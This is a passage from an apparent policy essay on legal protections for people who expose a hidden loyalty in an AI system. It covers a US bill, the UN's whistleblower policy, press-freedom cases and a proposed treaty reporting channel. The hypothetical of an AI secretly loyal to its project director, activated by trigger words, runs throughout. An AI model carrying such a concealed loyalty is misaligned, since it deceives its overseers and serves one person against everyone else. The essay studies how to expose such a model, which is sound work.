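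The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report security flaws, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger. The last category matters because AI can be dangerous without breaking any law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this problem in June 2024. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. An AI's hidden loyalty to its project's director is one danger that existing law might not forbid.

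But the bill would not cover the tester in a national project if she worked for the government. The general law for federal employees, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, excludes the intelligence agencies, so she would have only the weaker rules described above. Nationalising an AI company could therefore deprive its staff of the new protection. The bill would not cover an international body's staff either. Company employees working under a government contract might be able to sue over a dismissal, but *Egan* would probably still apply if the government revoked their clearances.

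### The UN's protection policy

The UN adopted its current whistleblower protection policy in January 2017 and revised it that November. A staff member can report misconduct to her head of department or to the Office of Internal Oversight Services, which investigates wrongdoing inside the UN. If someone retaliates against her, she can ask the UN's Ethics Office for help.

The policy is broader than American law in one respect, because it sometimes protects reports to outsiders. The report must be necessary to avoid a serious threat to public health and safety, substantial damage to the UN's operations, or a breach of national or international law. The whistleblower must also have grounds to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence if she reports internally, or have already done so and heard nothing for six months. She may not accept payment for it. If the tester worked under this policy,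 she could argue that it allowed her to warn a government or even a newspaper, though possibly only after six months.

The Ethics Office decides whether there is a plausible case of retaliation and, if so, asks the internal investigators to examine it. The UN must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. An American agency defending its decision to revoke a clearance needs to show only that it would more likely than not have done the same. The Ethics Office cannot impose a remedy and can only make recommendations to the UN's own management.

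UN staff can challenge a dismissal in the UN Dispute Tribunal and then in an appeals tribunal. This gives them an advantage over American intelligence employees, but the UN can usually pay compensation instead of reinstating them, and the payment normally cannot exceed two years' salary. The UN's immunity mostly prevents staff from suing in national courts.

### James Wasserstrom and Anders Kompass

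James Wasserstrom, an American, oversaw public utilities for the UN mission in Kosovo. In 2007 he reported that he suspected colleagues of taking bribes connected with a planned power station. The mission closed his office, and UN police detained him at the border, searched his home and put up his photograph to keep him out of UN buildings.

The UN Ethics Office thought a staff member had a plausible case that his mission had retaliated against him, but UN investigators concluded that it had not. The Dispute Tribunal disagreed in 2012 and later awarded him $65,000. In 2014 the appeals tribunal overturned the finding in his favour. It held that the Ethics Office only makes recommendations, which staff cannot challenge before the tribunals. The UN's 2017 policy keeps this rule, but lets staff contest what management does in response to a recommendation. Staff can also ask the ethics chief of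 another UN organisation for a second opinion if the Ethics Office finds no plausible case.

In July 2014 Anders Kompass, a Swedish human rights official at the UN in Geneva, gave French diplomats a confidential UN report in which children in the Central African Republic described sexual abuse by French soldiers and other peacekeepers. The UN suspended him in April 2015 for leaking it. Within weeks, the UN Dispute Tribunal ordered the UN to lift the suspension. An independent panel criticised the UN's failure to act on the abuse, and investigators cleared Kompass in January 2016. He resigned that year, saying that the officials responsible had faced no consequences. French judges later closed the abuse case without bringing any soldier to trial.

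The tribunal acted much faster for Kompass than for Wasserstrom. Kompass challenged a suspension, which was plainly a management decision, while Wasserstrom challenged the Ethics Office's handling of his complaint. The tester would be in a stronger position if the project punished her formally than if it slowly took away her work.

There is little independent evidence on how often the UN protects whistleblowers, and much of it predates the 2017 policy. The Government Accountability Project, an American group that represents whistleblowers, found that only a few per cent of those who sought the Ethics Office's protection in its early years received it. The group campaigns for stronger rules, and some of the requests were probably ordinary workplace disputes. In 2018 the UN system's Joint Inspection Unit found that no UN organisation's whistleblower policy met all of its standards. Neither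 finding shows how well the 2017 policy works, but they give little reason to be confident that an international AGI body would protect staff who report abuse.

### What the press can publish

If the tester gave her results to a newspaper, the American government would struggle to stop the paper from publishing them. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not justified a ban on publishing the secret Vietnam history that Ellsberg had leaked. By then, court orders had stopped the newspapers from publishing it for about two weeks.

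The ruling might not cover every story about AI. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive* magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided it. If courts followed that case, a newspaper could probably report that an AI had a hidden loyalty, but might have to leave out the words that activated it.

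The 1971 ruling did not protect Ellsberg, whom prosecutors charged under the Espionage Act. The judge dismissed his case only because of government misconduct, which included a burglary at his psychiatrist's office. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not entitle reporters to refuse to testify before a grand jury about their sources. A source may therefore be identified and prosecuted even if her story is published.

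Editors may also hold back a story voluntarily. The *New York Times* held its story on the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance for about a year before publishing it in December 2005, partly because officials said it would help terrorists. An editor would find it even harder to judge a claim that exposing an AI's flaw would help China. The editor would also need test logs to confirm the tester's story, and taking them out of the laboratory is the act most likely to lead to prosecution.

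### Press restrictions since 2025

In October 2025 the Pentagon introduced rules under which reporters could lose their credentials for seeking information from staff not authorised to give it (Cobb, 2026, *Pentagon's Escort Policy for Journalists Temporarily Reinstated By Court*). Dozens of news organisations gave up their credentials rather than accept the limits, according to TheWrap's *Hegseth Dodges Impeachment Questions, Only Calls on Conservative Outlets*. The *New York Times* sued.

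Judge Paul Friedman ruled in March 2026 that the rules violated the First Amendment. The Pentagon then closed the reporters' workspace and required an escort for every journalist in the building. On 9 April Friedman struck down parts of the new policy too, finding that it used only "slightly different language". Later that month an appeals court voted two to one to let the Pentagon require escorts during its appeal (Blackburn, 2026, *Federal appeals court allows Pentagon to temporarily require escorts for journalists*).

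In a further order, a judge told the Pentagon to lift the escort rule for the newspaper's journalists (ABC News, *Judge orders Pentagon to lift policy that NYT journalists be accompanied*, 2026). In July the appeals court again sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one (CBS News, *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*, 2026). It heard further arguments on 16 November, when one judge said the Pentagon had "dressed this wolf up in sheep's clothing" (Dreid, *Media Escort Rule 'Wolf In Sheep's Clothing'*, 2026).

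The White House has restricted reporters more openly. In September 2026 it barred more than 70 CNN, MS NOW and Politico journalists. Judge Timothy Kelly, a Trump appointee, temporarily restored their access on 24 September and granted a longer injunction on 13 October. He rejected the government's national security argument because Trump's statements suggested he wanted more favourable coverage, according to KJZZ's *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House* (2026). The government said it would appeal. On 2 December Kelly heard arguments about access to the Oval Office and Air Force One, which the outlets still lack, according to IBTimes UK's *'Severe Retaliation'*.

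These disputes are about access to buildings, and sources can still leak to reporters who have no press pass. The escort rule could still discourage sources, because an official would be listening if a tester talked to a reporter in a Pentagon corridor. The rulings by Friedman and Kelly also help a secret source less than they help journalists, who could sue in their own names, because she would have to reveal her identity to sue.

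### More routes to a story, or more governments to punish a source

A multinational staff would give reporters more people to talk to in more countries, and one government's secrets can leak through an ally's employees. In early 2003 the US National Security Agency asked its British counterpart, GCHQ, to help spy on UN Security Council delegations before a vote on Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, leaked the request, and the *Observer* in London published it. Britain charged her under its Official Secrets Act, which has no public-interest defence, but dropped the case in February 2004.

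News organisations can also move a story out of a government's reach. In July 2013 British officials watched journalists at the *Guardian* in London destroy computers containing documents from Edward Snowden. The newspaper kept reporting on the documents from New York, where the US Supreme Court's 1971 Pentagon Papers ruling made a ban on publication unlikely.

A source could not escape as easily. International staff usually have immunity only for official acts, and the head of their organisation can waive it. Member states might also agree to punish leaks on each other's behalf. The 1957 treaty that created Euratom, Europe's joint nuclear energy body, requires each member to treat a leak of protected information as a breach of its own secrecy laws and to prosecute a suspect in its jurisdiction if another affected member asks. A similar clause in an AGI treaty would let the government that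 benefited from the hidden loyalty demand the tester's prosecution in London or Berlin.

European staff would have a protection that Americans lack, because the European Court of Human Rights weighs the public's interest in a disclosure even in cases about state secrets. Constantin Bucur, a Romanian intelligence officer, revealed illegal telephone tapping at a press conference in 1996 and received a suspended prison sentence. The court ruled in 2013 that Romania had violated his freedom of expression, partly because the public had a strong interest in knowing about the tapping. The ruling came almost 17 years after his disclosure.

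Whether these routes outweigh the extra danger depends on how many people know the secret and how frightened they are. Suppose ten people in a national project know about the hidden loyalty, and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. There is then a 40% chance that at least one will. If 30 people know in a joint project, that chance rises to 79%. But if the threat of prosecution in several countries cut each person's chance in the joint project to 2%, the chance of exposure would fall to 45%, and below about 1.7% each, exposure would be less likely than in the national project. These numbers are invented, and colleagues who all fear the same director would not decide independently.

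An AGI treaty could make leaks less necessary by letting any staff member who discovers a hidden loyalty in the AI report it to the delegate of any founding government, and by making them immune from prosecution for doing so. The delegate would have the clearance and experts to check the evidence, which a newspaper might not, and a reason to act if the AI could be used against their own country. The United States would also have to change its law, because its whistleblower rules do not protect someone who gives classified information to a foreign government, even one that is a partner in the project.
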